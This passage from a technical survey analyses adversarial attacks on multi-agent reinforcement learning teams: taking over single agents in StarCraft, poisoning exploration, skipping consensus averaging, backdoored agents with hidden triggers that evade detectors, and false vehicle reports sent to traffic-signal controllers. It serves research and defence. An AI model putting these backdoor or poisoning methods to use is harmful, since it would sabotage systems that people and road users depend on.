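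Teams trained with VDN showed the same pattern on 25m. They won 70 to 76% of their games when the attacker controlled one Marine, 11 to 14% when it controlled three, and about 1% when it controlled five. Hu and Zhang also attacked the Colossus in 1c3s5z teams trained with VDN and QTRAN. Changing four or five of its actions reduced the win rate to about 4% for VDN and 0% for QTRAN.

### What agent-steps measure and what they hide

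The table below compares these attacks by their share of agent-steps, counting only those at which the attacker changed an action. For example, four changed actions by the Colossus in a 45-step game are 1% of the game's 405 agent-steps.

| Attack | Agents struck | Changed actions per game | Share of agent-steps | Remaining win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, one Marine | 1 of 3 | 4.3 | 6.2% | 0% |
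| 1c3s5z, Colossus | 1 of 9 | 4 | 1.0% | 0–0.1% |
| 1c3s5z, Stalker and Zealot | 2 of 9 | 30–31 | 3% | 48–50% |
| 8m, two Marines | 2 of 8 | 3.5–3.8 | 1.6–1.8% | 8–13% |
| 25m, one Marine | 1 of 25 | 30–52 | 2.6–3.3% | 66–74% |
| 25m, three Marines | 3 of 25 | 11 | 0.9% | 44–45% |
| 25m, five Marines | 5 of 25 | 19 | 1.3% | 16–19% |

The attack on the Colossus and the attack on five Marines both use about 1% of the team's agent-steps. An intruder who has broken into one agent can carry out the first, but the second requires being able to control a fifth of the team at any moment, even though most of that control goes unused. The attack on one Marine in 25m uses more than twice the share of agent-steps that the attack on five does, yet it may be the only one available to an intruder.

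This measure also counts every agent and every moment equally, although attacking a Stalker and a Zealot together took three times as many changed actions as attacking the Colossus and achieved far less. It also doesn't capture how long the effect of a change lasts. If four bad moves get a unit killed on 3m, the team has to fight on without it, but the count stays at four because a dead unit has no actions left to change.

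Finally, the share depends on how long the game lasts, which the attack can alter. On 2s3z, the eleven changed actions make up 1.8% of the agent-steps in a 120-step game, but they would make up 4.6% in a 48-step game.

### Why choosing the agents is a hard problem

Hu and Zhang fixed the compromised agents before training and left the question of how to choose them to future work. They tested one of the 53,130 possible sets of five Marines from 25. A full search would have to train an attacker for every set, because the damage depends on what the chosen agents learn to do together.

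An attacker who tests each agent separately and picks the most damaging ones may not find the most damaging combination. In the long attacks on 1c3s5z, controlling the Stalker alone lowered the win rate by 13 to 20 points, and controlling the Zealot alone lowered it by 20 to 22. Controlling both lowered it by 70 to 75 points, about twice the sum. This may be partly because a team with strength to spare can still win after losing a little strength, and starts to lose games only once that margin is gone.

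The jobs that depend on different agents can also overlap. Suppose a team has six equally valuable jobs. Losing agent A stops jobs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Losing B stops jobs 1, 2 and 5, and losing C stops jobs 3, 4 and 6. A is the most damaging single choice, but losing A and either of the others stops only five jobs, while losing B and C stops all six.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of overlap to prove that the general problem is NP-hard. They turn the maximum coverage problem, which asks for the $k$ sets that together cover the most elements, into a choice of $k$ agents whose loss stops the most jobs. Maximum coverage is known to be NP-hard, and a method that quickly solved every case of the agent problem would also quickly solve maximum coverage. A particular team can still be easy to search.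 Picking one agent from 25 takes only 25 tests, but there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to pick 100 agents from 1,000.

### Choosing a new target at every step

At every time step, Zhou and Liu choose which agents to attack and what actions those agents should take, so they don't have to train an attacker for each set of victims. They then alter the victims' observations by up to 0.1 per feature to induce those actions. Like the adaptive choice in AdapAM, this requires access to every agent's sensors.

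The search uses differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate answers. Each of the 400 candidates specifies the victims and an action for each. The method makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two existing ones to a third, then mixing the result with a fourth. It keeps the new candidate if the team's estimated value is lower.

This search is more work than a single victim requires. With eight agents and 14 actions each, there are at most 112 combinations of agent and action, fewer than the candidates in the starting population. With two victims the number rises to 5,488, and a search that skips most combinations begins to save work.

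Zhou and Liu keep the team's policies fixed, add occasional random actions and train a new network to estimate the rewards that follow. They don't use the team's own joint value because it assumes optimal play. If the new estimate allows for random actions at later steps too, it can reflect some of the outcomes that optimal play avoids. With a 5% chance of the wrong action at each step, the value of the agent taking action 1 at the second step falls from 49 to about 42, because the agent now sometimes reaches −100 by accident. The gap between the two actions is then about 8 at the second step and about 2 at the first, which gives the attacker a reason to wait.

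In the experiments, replacing QMIX's own joint value with the new network made no consistent difference to attacks on QMIX teams. The new network helped more against VDN, whose additive value describes the team less accurately. On a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, with one victim per step, VDN's win rate was 42% when the attack used VDN's own value and 6% when it used the new network.

The next table gives the win rates of QMIX teams. The two attacks used for comparison are a gradient-sign attack and a two-step attack that learns harmful target actions. Both are aimed at randomly chosen agents, which also change at every time step.

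| Map | No attack | Critical agent, one per step | Gradient sign, one random agent | Learned actions, one random agent | Critical agents, two per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97% | 84% | 90% | 77% | 29% |
| 2s3z | 97% | 52% | 65% | 87% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 90% | 32% | 65% | 65% | 0% |

Zhou and Liu played only 32 games per test, so most of the differences between attacks with one victim could be chance. The gap on 3s5z is convincingly large, and the choice of agent should matter more there because the team contains different kinds of unit. On 8m all the agents are Marines, and the attack with learned actions did at least as well on randomly chosen agents. Even on 3s5z the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the agent, because the three methods also choose their target actions differently.

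Attacking two agents instead of one had a much larger effect, lowering the win rate on 8m from 84% to 29%, although two of eight agents are only a quarter of the team. Because these attacks strike at every step, they use 12.5% of the agent-steps with one victim and 25% with two, far more than Hu and Zhang's.

### Finding weak points in teams of hundreds

In their vulnerability paper, Li and colleagues study much larger teams of 50 to 400 agents. These teams use mean-field methods, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others instead of tracking them individually. The attacker picks $k$ agents at the start of an episode and keeps them throughout.

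To avoid training attackers for every possible set, Li and colleagues first estimate the damage from recordings of normal play. For each agent they learn a pessimistic value $V^i(\epsilon^i,\xi)$. Here $\epsilon^i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is compromised and 0 if it isn't, and $\xi$ is the compromised share of the team. At each update, they subtract

$$(\epsilon^i+\xi+\epsilon^i\xi)\,\lVert Q^i\rVert$$

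from the usual estimate, where $\lVert Q^i\rVert$ measures the size of the agent's action values in normal play. The value thus falls when the agent itself is compromised, when more of its teammates are, and further when both are true. A second procedure builds the set one agent at a time. It either takes the agent with the largest estimated damage at each stage or learns a selection policy by reinforcement learning. Only then do Li and colleagues train a real attacker for the chosen agents.

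This estimate makes the choice much easier than the original problem, but at a price. For a fixed $k$ in a team of $N$, the share $\xi$ is $k/N$ whichever agents the attacker picks. The sum of the values is therefore

$$\sum_i V^i(0,k/N)-\sum_{i\in K}\big[V^i(0,k/N)-V^i(1,k/N)\big].$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the choice of agents, so the set with the greatest estimated damage consists of the $k$ agents with the largest individual drops. In the example with six jobs, a separate score for each agent can't show that B and C complement each other.

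When Li and colleagues trained the attackers, the estimates still correlated strongly with the measured values, at 0.97 in *Battle*, where two armies fight on a grid, and 0.91 in a task where taxis search for passengers. One of the two selection procedures did more damage than five other ways of choosing agents in 17 of 18 settings, which also included a flock that follows fixed rules. Overlaps between particular agents may therefore have mattered little in these tasks.

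The advantage of learned selection over random selection varied. With 18 of 144 *Battle* agents compromised, learned selection lowered the team's reward to 505, compared with 731 for random selection. With 8 of 64 compromised, the rewards were 282 and 298, a small difference given the standard deviation of 77 for random selection.

These figures are rewards, not win rates, so they don't show whether a team could still do its job. They are also hard to compare across numbers of attackers. In the 50-taxi task, for example, the reported reward under random selection rises from 34 with four compromised taxis to 617 with 36, though one would expect it to fall. In most of the settings, an eighth or more of the team is compromised, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a single compromised agent.

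The maps of individual agents are more useful for that question. In *Battle*, the estimated loss was greatest for agents on the side facing the enemy. In the taxi task, it was greatest near the centre, where most passengers appear. The agents with the most neighbours in view were not especially good targets, because units in the middle of a crowd fight less than those at the front.

Li and colleagues also map how much one marked attacker harms each teammate, and they explain the pattern by the attacker's position. But their formula for the map includes only the share of agents that are compromised, not which ones, so as written it would give the teammates the same scores wherever the attacker stood. The map may show which agents are generally sensitive to a compromised teammate, but it isn't evidence that a particular attacker misled or blocked them.

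### Striking the agents that come to help

A team can sometimes recover from one member's brief failure because the others adjust. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits these adjustments by targeting one agent and then the teammates most likely to help it.

The Wolfpack attack first forces one randomly chosen agent to take the action with the lowest joint value $Q_{tot}$. For each of the next three steps, it does the same to a group of $m$ teammates. The attacker picks them by predicting their response to the first strike rather than observing it. It calculates how one training update in response to that strike would change each agent's action values, converts the old and new values into probabilities, and selects the $m$ agents whose probabilities would change most.

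To time the attack, the method also uses a transformer that learns how battles develop and predicts how far $Q_{tot}$ would fall over the four steps of an attack starting now or at any of the next 19 steps. The attacker is more likely to begin when the predicted fall is large. The method needs the team's joint value function, including the mixing network, which agents normally don't use after training. It also has the weakness shown in Hu and Zhang's second example, because it always forces the lowest-valued action.

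Lee and colleagues compared the Wolfpack attack with an earlier attack that strikes one agent at a time. They gave both attacks the same number of time steps, but the Wolfpack attack usually struck several agents in each step, using at most $1+3m$ agent-steps per wave. Its total budget in agent-steps was therefore often much larger.

| Map | No attack | One agent at a time | Wolfpack | Maximum agent-steps, one at a time | Maximum agent-steps, Wolfpack |
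|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99.2% | 66.5% | 31.0% | 4 or 8 | the same |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2% | 72.4% | 84.4% | 4 or 8 | the same |
| 2s3z | 98.0% | 54.0% | 39.8% | 8 | 14 |
| 8m | 97.6% | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4 | 10 |
| MMM (ten units a side) | 99.2% | 70.6% | 10.4% | 8 | 26 |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 8 | 26 |

The paper gives conflicting numbers of attacked steps for 3m and 3s_vs_3z. Whichever numbers are correct, the two attacks use equal numbers of agent-steps on these maps because the follow-up group has only one member. Wolfpack did much more damage than the other attack on 3m but less on 3s_vs_3z. Its largest advantages came on 8m and MMM, where it also attacked about two and a half to three times as many agent-steps.

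In another test, on 8m and MMM, Lee and colleagues kept the number of attacked agents the same but replaced the predicted helpers with the agents closest to the first target, or chose both agents and times at random. Both changes weakened the attack. In one MMM battle, the distance rule missed a Medivac, a flying unit that heals others, and the Medivac kept the first target alive. The Wolfpack method selected the Medivac, a unit guarding the target, and two units shooting at the target's attackers. This battle supports the idea that help from teammates protects a team, though it is only one illustrated example.

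On the maps that both studies used, Hu and Zhang's attack left teams with lower win rates than Wolfpack did, and it used fewer agent-steps. On 8m, it changed five to seven actions and the team won at most 0.2% of games, while Wolfpack used up to ten agent-steps and the team won 11.4%. The difference was larger on 1c3s5z, where the team won almost no games when Hu and Zhang's attack changed four of the Colossus's actions, but won 59.2% when Wolfpack used up to 26 agent-steps.

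The two studies attacked different teams. Hu and Zhang trained their attacker against the team it would face, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs on separate runs, so the target team did not shape the attack. Wolfpack also begins with a random agent, whereas Hu and Zhang's attacker could concentrate on the Colossus throughout. An attacker that has practiced against its target and controls a valuable unit may therefore have little need to attack the helpers. Lee and colleagues' method matters more to an attacker who can reach several agents but has no single unit the team depends on.

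Training against the Wolfpack attack made teams much harder to defeat. Averaged over the six maps, teams with this training won 93.4% of their games under the attack, compared with 39.4% for ordinary QMIX teams. In replays, the trained teams' agents that the attacker had not struck moved forward to shield the first target and shot at the enemies attacking it.

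## Compromising one agent during training

Teams that trained against the Wolfpack attack learned to protect its first target. If an attacker tampers with one agent before deployment, its teammates may also be able to adapt, because they observe the bad behaviour while their policies can still change. They might learn to work around the compromised agent, but they might also learn the wrong responses to its behaviour, or learn to rely on an agent that will later act against them.

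Some training-time attacks affect the whole team rather than a single agent. For example, flipping the sign of some of the team's rewards corrupts a signal that all the agents share.

### Tampering disguised as exploration

When Q-learning agents explore by taking random actions, the results go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the algorithm draws its training examples. In *Model and Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tamper with how these actions are sampled. They model how the sampled actions affect the replay buffer and, through it, the team's performance, and derive two attacks from that model. They limit the attack budget so that the other agents cannot distinguish the tampering from exploration noise.

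The two-step game used earlier to compare VDN and QMIX shows how this kind of tampering could do lasting harm. The risky game pays 8 if both agents choose B, but only 1 if just one of them does. If an attacker prevents agent 2 from ever choosing B there during training, the buffer never contains the payoff of 8. The team therefore learns that the risky game pays at most 1, and it keeps choosing the safe game, which pays 7, even after the attack ends.

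Teammates would hardly notice such a gap, but an operator with a log of exploratory actions might. If 14 actions are equally likely, the chance that a particular one is missing from 41 exploratory actions is below 5%. At an exploration rate of 5%, one agent takes 41 exploratory actions in about 820 steps. A milder bias would take longer to find.

Wu and colleagues argue that results from attacks at deployment may overstate the damage, because the learners were not trained to anticipate an attacker. Experiments by Lee and colleagues partly support this, since training against the Wolfpack attack removed most of its damage. But those teams had trained against the same kind of attack they later faced.

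Wu and colleagues report that their attacks significantly undermine the learning algorithms, even though the learners observe the poisoned experience and can adapt to it.

Whether a deployment attack overstates the damage also depends on what the result is meant to predict. If a team's policies stay fixed after deployment, the measured damage is what that team would suffer, but it may be too high for a team that keeps learning. A fair test would give the same attacker the same budget against two versions of a team, only one of which had trained with the attacker present. Comparing a training-time attack with a takeover isn't a fair test, because an attacker who must pass for exploration noise can change far fewer actions.

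### When one agent ignores the averaging rule

Some teams train without a central computer. Each agent receives a private reward, and together they try to maximise the average of all their rewards. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, attack a method of this kind. Every agent $i$ keeps its own estimate $V$ of the team's future reward, with parameters $v^i$. At each step it adjusts the estimate using its own reward, then averages the result with its neighbours' parameters:

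$$\tilde v^i_t=v^i_t+\alpha_t\,\delta^i_t\,\nabla_v V(s_t;v^i_t),\qquad v^i_{t+1}=\sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde v^j_t .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and $\delta^i_t$ is the error in the agent's estimate, computed from its own reward. Each agent's weights $c_{ij}$ add up to 1. The agents average the parameters of a reward model in the same way. The averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards, so each agent can improve its policy for the team's benefit.

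The malicious agent sends its parameters to the others but skips the averaging step. Figura and colleagues prove that all the agents' estimates then converge, with probability 1, to those that fit the malicious agent's reward alone. The policies settle at a local maximum of the malicious agent's objective, as far as the approximate estimates allow.

The proof first shows that all the parameters stay bounded. It then shows that the malicious agent's parameters converge, because that agent ignores the others and learns only from its own reward. Finally, it shows that the disagreement between agents shrinks to zero, because all the other agents keep averaging their parameters. Since the malicious agent's parameters don't depend on the others', the team can only agree on the malicious agent's values. The policies change more slowly than the estimates, so the proof can treat the policies as fixed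 during these steps and deal with their convergence afterwards.

A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Five agents each hold one number, and in each round they average all five numbers with equal weight. The malicious agent starts at 0 and the others start at 10. If every agent averaged honestly, they would all reach 8 and stay there. If the malicious agent keeps its number at 0, the others fall to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on, reaching 0.12 after 20 rounds.

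In real training, the loyal agents' own rewards keep pulling them back. Suppose that before each round of averaging they move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back to 10. They then settle at

$$\frac{8\alpha}{0.2+0.8\alpha},$$

which is 2.9 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.4 for $\alpha=0.01$. The theorem requires the step size to shrink towards zero while the averaging continues at full strength, and this is why the malicious agent wins completely. With a fixed step size, the loyal agents' rewards would keep some influence.

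The theorem also assumes exactly one malicious agent, which sends the same values to all its neighbours, and a network that is connected on average. Rewards must be bounded, every agent must observe the full state, and the estimates must be linear functions of features that all agents share.

Figura and colleagues also ran a simulation with neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. Five agents on a six-by-six grid each had to reach their own target square and avoid collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their targets. When one agent was malicious, only that agent reached its target. Its reward depended on its own distance from its target and on its own collisions, so agents that had adopted its objective had no reason to go to their own targets, and it didn't need to block or lure them.

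In this case, learning alongside the attacker causes the damage. However, the attack only works on agents that exchange parameters. VDN, QMIX and MAPPO train centrally and have no averaging step for an agent to skip.

A loyal agent can protect itself by ignoring extreme messages. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which each agent reduces each neighbour's message to a single number, then discards up to $H$ numbers above its own and up to $H$ below it before averaging. In grid simulations averaged over five runs, a single bad agent defeated the team when $H$ was 0, whether it was greedy, faulty (always sending the same values) or strategic (leading its teammates to minimise their own returns). With $H=1$, the loyal agents learned near-optimal policies against all three.

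The guarantee behind this defence requires a well-connected network with at most $H$ malicious agents among any loyal agent's neighbours. For $H=1$, well-connected means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with three or more neighbours outside its group. Four agents can't meet this condition even if they are all connected, because splitting them into two pairs leaves each agent with only two neighbours outside its pair. The guarantee against one malicious agent therefore requires a team of at least five.

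If all the loyal agents receive the same reward, malicious messages can't distort the final estimates, but the malicious agent can still do harm through its actions.

### Normal behaviour until a trigger appears

A backdoored agent behaves normally until its trigger appears, so unlike an agent that misbehaves throughout training, it gives its teammates nothing to adapt to before then. Zheng and colleagues used distance as the trigger for one backdoored team member, and a backdoor in a traffic-control policy responds to particular vehicle positions and speeds. In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), one adversary's actions instead trigger backdoors in the other agents. Only one agent has to attack deliberately at deployment, but the attacker must first have tampered with the training of that agent's teammates.

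In *BLAST* (2025), Fang, Yan and colleagues plant the backdoor in a single agent. The attacker either joins the system as a user and brings a retrained agent, or is a contractor who trains the agents for someone else. Yu, Yan and Liu described the same two routes in an earlier version of the attack, *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A peer-reviewed version of *BLAST* by Fang and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive Communications and Networking* in 2026.

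The trigger is a short sequence of moves by an enemy unit under the attacker's control. Once the sequence is complete, the agent acts harmfully for a set number of steps. The attacker therefore needs access to the agent's network before deployment and, after deployment, control of something the agent can see.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker retrains one agent from a fully trained team and leaves the others frozen. In the few practice games that contain the trigger, the agent earns a different reward during the attack period. Part of this reward grows as the teammates' next observations come closer to those recorded when the team's reward was at its lowest. The rest depends on how many teammates choose a different next action than they would have if the agent had behaved normally. As in the minority-influence attack, only the agent's effect on its teammates counts, not their effect on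 it.

BLAST freezes the backdoored agent's teammates, so they never learn from its behaviour. For them, the attack is equivalent to an ordinary takeover at deployment, so BLAST can't show whether a team that kept learning would adapt.

The table gives the win rates in StarCraft.

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
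| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

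"Attack success" is the relative fall in win rate from the clean team to the triggered one, so a value of 81.1% doesn't mean that the team lost 81.1% of its games. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack*, which describes the earlier version of the attack, reports 91.6% against VDN and QMIX teams.

Without the trigger, the backdoor lowered the team's reward by 1.5 to 3.8% and its win rate by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points. An operator with a clean team for comparison might notice the larger drops. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, the operator would need about 160 games with each team for MAPPO on 2s3z and about 2,200 for VDN on 8m.

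### Influence or a missing fighter

Fang and colleagues don't test a team with the agent removed, so the win rates combine the loss of a fighter with any harm from misled teammates. On 3m, the loss of a fighter could explain nearly all of the drop in performance. The triggered QMIX team earned a reward of 2.28 out of 20, or about 42 points before scaling. By the square law, two Marines fighting three equal enemies would do about 34 points of damage before they died. But the trained Marines were better than the scripted ones, so two of them might have done more damage without the compromised agent.

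A test of the altered reward on 8m is weak evidence that influence matters more there. When Fang and colleagues rewarded the agent only for changing its teammates' next actions, attack success was 16.4%, and the VDN team still won about 80% of its games. If that agent stopped fighting during the attack, its absence alone was not enough to defeat the team. But it may have kept fighting, because it started from a normal policy and earned the ordinary reward again after the attack period. Rewarding it only for bringing teammates closer to failure raised attack success to 84.4%, and combining the two rewards raised it to 96.7%. As with minority influence, changing teammates' actions does little harm unless it brings them closer to failure.

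In replays on the 8m and 2s3z maps, the backdoored agent left the fight but stayed within its teammates' sight, and some teammates moved to worse positions. The teammates also attacked less, moved more and stopped concentrating their fire. Fang and colleagues compare only one clean and one triggered game per map. A team losing for another reason might also show some of these changes.

Fang and colleagues also tested VDN and QMIX teams in Pursuit, where eight agents try to surround ten evaders. Reward fell in games with the trigger and recovered to its original level in games without it. In one example, most agents' rewards didn't rise again soon after the attack period ended. The researchers attribute the delay to the poor positions the backdoored agent had led its teammates into.

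### Three defences

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are methods for finding unusual patterns in a network's internal activity. Fang and colleagues tried both on the VDN agent from 8m, with 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones, and neither could separate the two groups.

The third defence, BIRD, tries to reconstruct the trigger and checks whether it causes an abnormal drop in reward. It detected two of the nine backdoored models, VDN on 3m and MAPPO on 2s3z. Fang and colleagues attribute the failures to the delay between the trigger and the harmful behaviour, since BIRD checks for a drop only while the trigger is present. They don't report how often it flags clean models, so even the two detections are hard to interpret. A defence that tracked the reward for longer after each suspected trigger might do better. Fang and colleagues suggest looking for anomalies in whole sequences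 of observations, but they consider this an open problem.

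## Traffic signals and connected vehicles

Several of the studies above cite the danger to traffic lights or self-driving cars as a reason for studying these attacks. Researchers have tested attacks on both in traffic simulators, where the damage appears as longer waits, queues and collisions. In many of these experiments, the attacker is a driver outside the team of signals who may only want a shorter trip.

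### Signals as agents

In a learned signal system, each intersection is an agent. It observes the traffic on the roads leading to it, and its action is to choose a phase, which is a set of movements that get a green light together. It receives a reward for reducing delay.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) describes a typical design for one intersection in Cologne. The intersection has four incoming roads, called approaches, each with two lanes controlled by the signal. Every ten seconds the controller receives 16 numbers, the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of the eight lanes, and picks one of eight phases. Each change of phase includes three seconds of yellow. No phase gives green to conflicting movements, so even the worst choice causes delay rather than a collision.

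Let $C_t$ measure congestion at step $t$: the total waiting time of the first vehicles divided by 200 seconds, plus the total queue divided by 40 vehicles. The reward is the fall in congestion since the last decision, $C_t-C_{t+1}$. It may seem odd to reward a fall instead of a low level, but discounting makes the two nearly the same:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(C_t-C_{t+1})=C_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C_{t+1}.$$

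The controller cannot change the starting congestion $C_0$, so it earns the most by keeping all later congestion low.

Signals in a network do not always share one reward. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulate four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, where each signal learns independently from the waiting times at its own intersection. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) train nine signals on a three-by-three grid in central Athens, using centralised training with decentralised execution. In MA2C, another training algorithm, neighbouring signals exchange messages, and events at distant intersections count for less than nearby ones.

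Even signals with separate rewards affect one another, because they pass on the same vehicles. Let $q^j_t$ be the queue at intersection $j$, $a^j_t$ the vehicles that arrive during a step and $d^j_t$ those that get through. Then

$$q^j_{t+1}=q^j_t+a^j_t-d^j_t,\qquad a^j_t=e^j_t+\sum_i p_{ij}\,d^i_{t-\ell_{ij}}.$$

Here $e^j_t$ counts vehicles that enter from outside the network, $p_{ij}$ is the share of vehicles leaving $i$ that drive to $j$, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the travel time from $i$ to $j$. One signal's departures become the next signal's arrivals a little later. The equations leave out the reverse effect, in which a queue that fills the whole road stops vehicles from leaving the previous intersection even when they have a green light.

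### A small queue example

Suppose two roads cross at a traffic signal. Six vehicles a minute arrive from the north and twelve from the east, and a road with a continuous green light could let through 30 a minute. Yellow takes up 10% of the time. The signal gives the north a green light 30% of the time and the east 60%, so it can let through up to 9 vehicles a minute from the north and 18 from the east.

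For random arrivals at rate $\lambda$ and random service at rate $\mu$, the simplest queueing model gives an average time in the queue, including service, of

$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda},$$

as long as $\mu$ is larger than $\lambda$. The model ignores the alternation of red and green, but it shows how delay depends on spare capacity. The table compares the normal timing with two cases in which false reports from the north persuade the signal to shift green time.

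| Green time, north and east | Served per minute, north and east | Average delay, north | Average delay, east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 9 and 18 | 20 s | 10 s |
| 45% and 45% | 13.5 and 13.5 | 8 s | 40 s |
| 60% and 30% | 18 and 9 | 5 s | Grows without limit |

The first shift saves each driver from the north 12 seconds and delays each driver from the east by another 30. With twice as many vehicles coming from the east, the average delay over all drivers rises from 13 seconds to 29. The second shift saves the northern drivers only three more seconds, but the eastern queue now grows by three vehicles a minute.

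After 20 minutes, that queue has 60 vehicles. If the road holds only 40, it fills up after about 13 minutes and starts to block the intersection behind it. The next intersection ahead receives nine vehicles a minute from this road instead of twelve, so its queues may get shorter for a while. When the normal timing returns, the signal releases 18 vehicles a minute towards that intersection until the backlog clears, which takes another ten minutes. If the next signal can't serve 18 a minute from that road, a queue forms there too.

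A fixed-time plan would keep the first row's timing regardless of what anyone reported. It also couldn't respond to a real change in demand, which is the reason to use a controller that takes reports as input.

### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker can corrupt the data that one intersection receives from its sensors, which is an observation attack on one member of the team. An attacker with full access could add or remove vehicles in the data and change the figures for any lane.

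An attacker could also take over the signal and choose the phases directly. In the example above, keeping the east on red would make its queue grow by twelve vehicles a minute, four times as fast as under the strongest false report in the table. By the earlier ordering of the two channels, a takeover does at least as much harm as false data at the same intersection if the attacker has the same knowledge. The attacks in the studies of learned signals discussed below all alter what the signals observe or plant a backdoor in them, so the studies don't show how much more harm a takeover would do.

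A driver whose vehicle reports false positions attacks the team from outside. The signal still receives a false observation, but the driver can normally only add cars to it, by pretending to be several vehicles (called a Sybil attack), and can't erase other people's cars. The driver may also just want a green light and harm others as a side effect, whereas an attacker who minimises the team's reward wants long queues everywhere.

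### Drivers who report extra vehicles

Traffic signals were vulnerable to false reports before they used learned policies. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues attacked I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that sets signals using data sent by vehicles. According to Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability would allow a single car* (2018), false data from one vehicle caused a fifth of the vehicles in the simulation to take seven minutes to cross an intersection that normally took half a minute.

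In a later study, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking agent to decide how many false vehicles to add on each approach to a signal that follows a rule based on waiting times. The agent learned to congest the approaches it targeted.

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies learned signal control under attack by vehicles that also learn. The study simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. MA2C controlled the 30 signals, which counted vehicles using messages the vehicles sent. Thirty of the vehicles (6%) colluded, and each could report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles.

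The colluders trained as their own cooperative team to reduce their average waiting time. They exchanged messages because two colluders who reach a signal from different roads compete for the same green light. They couldn't read the signals' policies. Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five groups of vehicles and compared the trained colluders with simple rules. Waiting times are averages in seconds.

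| What the 30 colluders report | Colluders' waiting time | Other vehicles' waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| Always five vehicles | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 3.1 | 34.7 |
| Always ten vehicles | 2.0 | 37.6 |
| A number chosen by the trained policy | 1.2 | 40.9 |

By always claiming ten vehicles, the colluders saved 94% as much time as they did with the trained policy, without any training. The trained policy took about 3,000 simulated episodes to learn. Qu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 episodes on real roads could take a year or more, so training there could take three years or more.

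The other vehicles lost far more time than the colluders gained. If the averages cover every vehicle, the trained group saved about 425 seconds in total while the other 463 vehicles lost about 7,200, or 17 seconds for every second saved. The harm varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 13 seconds over the five runs. In one run, the other vehicles even waited less when the colluders always reported five vehicles (22.0 seconds) than when they reported accurately (25.3). The differences between the kinds of false report are therefore too small to rank them by harm to other vehicles.

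The two columns are also hard to compare. Qu and colleagues say they chose the colluders at random, yet even those that behaved honestly had an average trip of 83 seconds, against 122 for the rest. The standard deviation between the five groups was only two seconds, so luck can't explain the gap. Perhaps the two averages count unfinished trips differently. The gap doesn't affect the comparison between rows.

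A larger group saved more time in total but less per member, which gives a colluder a reason to keep the group small. Small lies also helped the group, improving its reward by 65.7% with a maximum of three reported vehicles.

One vehicle can have more influence if signals also accept what its sensors detect. In this arrangement, called cooperative perception, an automated vehicle reports the other vehicles around it, so one false participant can report many vehicles that do not exist. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng trained an attacker to generate one fake automated vehicle and its supposed detections. The attack raised average vehicle delay by 62.5% at a signal with a learned controller, according to the abstract published by CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's centre for information security.

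### One false queue in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues studied how much an attacker needs to know. Their attacker controls only the report from the northern approach of the Cologne intersection, and may inflate it by up to 4, 10 or 20 vehicles in each of two lanes. It sees only the traffic on that approach and the signal's phases.

The attacker trains a surrogate on these observations, as in the black-box attacks described earlier. The surrogate predicted the controller's phase correctly 79% of the time with data from only one approach and 99% of the time with data from all four. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to find a false queue that makes the controller's normal choice less likely.

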